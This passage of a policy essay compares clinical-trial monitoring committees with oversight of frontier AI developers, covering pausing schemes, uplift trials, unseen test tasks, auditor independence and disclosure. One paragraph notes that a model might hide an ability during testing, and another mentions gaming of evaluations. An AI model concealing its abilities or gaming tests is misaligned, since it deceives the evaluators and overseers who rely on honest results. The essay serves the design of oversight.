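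Other proposals include parts of this design without using the medical terms. Under the licensing scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), a developer would predict its model's abilities before training, and monitors would compare each checkpoint with the prediction. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer would pause some of its work whenever a model failed a set of tests, and its rivals would pause related work too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a board of technical experts with legal power to halt a single national project. Before training could resume, staff would have to convince the board that the risk was tolerable.

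METR, one of the outside testers, already has an oversight body called the Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee. The committee dates from when METR was called ARC Evals, and is meant to hold the organisation accountable for the risks its experiments create. That is a narrower job than monitoring a developer, but it shows that some people who test for dangerous abilities accept that their own work needs oversight.

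### No control group and no agreed endpoint

An AI developer usually tests one model on a set of tasks against a threshold that its own experts chose, rather than comparing two randomised groups as a drug trial does.

Researchers can use random assignment to test whether a model helps people do something dangerous. They can give some volunteers the model and others none, then compare how well they perform a safe stand-in for the dangerous task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such experiments, including keeping the same version of the model throughout. A monitoring committee could oversee one much as it oversees a drug trial. It would face a problem that also arises in drug trials, because volunteers in the control group may use an AI model on their own, as patients in LIGHT could ask their doctors for Contrave.

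One of the guidelines, that researchers should claim a new effect only when the p-value is below 0.005, would be dangerous in a safety decision. That threshold is sensible for a claim that AI makes people more productive. For a claim that AI helps people make weapons, it means researchers need more evidence of harm than usual. A committee would need a separate standard that lets it recommend precautions on weaker evidence.

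For tests of what a model can do alone, developers can run the old and new models on identical tasks, or the same model with and without its safeguards. These comparisons show what has changed, but not whether, for example, a 20% success rate is dangerous. Stelling and colleagues point out that a model might also hide an ability during a test. Heart trials don't have this problem, because knowing they are in a trial doesn't let patients avoid a heart attack.

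Rare dangers are even harder to monitor. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that about 3,000 teams would have to try and fail before a developer could be 95% confident that fewer than one team in 1,000 would succeed. At $1 million per team, the test would cost about $3 billion.

A committee could hold an AI developer to rules written in advance, but it could not rely on an endpoint as unambiguous as death. Thresholds will sometimes need to change as researchers learn more. The charter should require that the people who propose a change have not seen the latest model's results, as the FDA wants when a trial changes its endpoint.

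### The developer sees the results first

A drug company doesn't have its trial's treatment codes, but AI engineers need to watch a model's scores throughout training to do their jobs. Nobody could keep a developer as unaware of its results as Pfizer was of the deaths among patients taking torcetrapib.

But an outside group could withhold some tests. It would write tasks that the developer had never seen, run them on the developer's computers so that the model never left the company, and send the results to the committee first. The developer could probably guess the outcome from its own tests, so the results wouldn't stay secret for long. The main benefit would be that the company could not select from the results or revise them. Unseen tasks would also be harder to game, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to guard against gaming.

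The role of the reporting statisticians would therefore transfer to AI developers better than the sponsor's blinding would. The outside analysts would need the original transcripts as well as the scores, because reviewers who work from summaries can make serious mistakes, as FOURIER showed. The analysts would still depend on the developer to give them the real model and all of its records.

### Models that change every week

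Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest listing the assumptions behind each finding, having the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, and conducting another review after a new release or a serious incident. A committee could do the same by attaching each recommendation to one saved version of the model.

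The mathematics of stopping boundaries carries over less well. Each look at a trial adds data about the same drug, so the committee can combine early and late results. But a model changes during training, so its earlier failures are weak evidence of what it can do now. The committee would need a full-sized test at every checkpoint.

The committee could still learn from the trend. Suppose the developer had predicted, as in *Certified Safe*, that the model would complete 7% of the tasks at the halfway point, but it completed 15%. The committee would then have a reason to meet again sooner, even though the score was below the 20% threshold.

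The committee would also have to work faster than its medical counterparts, which can take weeks to prepare for a meeting. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests letting any employee worried about an extreme and imminent risk trigger a short halt, with longer pauses needing approval from more senior people. The committee could meet during the short halt. A fixed schedule of reviews would still be useful, but it should be based on the amount of computing done instead of the calendar.

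### Too few qualified outsiders

Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to, or hope to. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company. Some of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, so they have both experience of auditing and an interest in the demand for it.

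The shortage of independent experts is less serious if no single member has to know everything. A statistician or chair from drug trials would understand interim results and pressure from a sponsor, and probably has no stake in an AI company. Biologists could grade answers about viruses without knowing how the model was trained. The committee might then need only one or two people with deep experience of frontier AI, and it could disclose their ties. Mixed membership and a ban on current payments from the developer could work, but a ban on all ties would probably fail.

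### Secrets that don't expire

Confidentiality is one of the weaker objections to a monitoring committee, because keeping secrets is part of such a committee's job. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict agreements. The board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted one.

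A developer could not safely publish everything its committee had seen, even after the committee finished its work, because a transcript that explains how to attack a power station may be dangerous for years. It could publish the committee's charter, the members' names and ties, the dates of meetings and whether it had followed each recommendation.

Rivals could infer something about the model's abilities even from a bare recommendation to pause, just as a trial's charter can help investors guess its results. *Coordinated Pausing* treats that as a benefit, because other developers would know to look for the same danger. Some might instead hurry to catch up. Delaying publication by a few weeks would reduce that risk without letting the company hide the disagreement permanently.

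### Advice without a regulator behind it

In drug trials, too, a monitoring committee can only advise the company, but the company knows that the FDA may later reject its drug. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that testing AI models makes sense only if regulations require independent audits and action on worrying results. It adds that this testing draws effort away from getting those regulations passed.

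The first half of the argument is strong when a company is determined to go ahead. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored often commit companies only to considering a pause, and leave unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. A committee could correctly recommend a pause under such a framework and have no effect.

Government institutes used monitoring committees for about 20 years before the FDA first mentioned them in a guideline, and that experience gave regulators a practice to base rules on. Voluntary committees at AI developers could do the same. Companies could also use them as an excuse to say that no law is necessary, although OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

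California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer could make this clearer by promising in its framework to tell the public within a month whenever it rejects a recommendation to pause. Concealing a rejection would then break the law, although the fine would be small for such a company. The developer could also remove the promise from its framework later.
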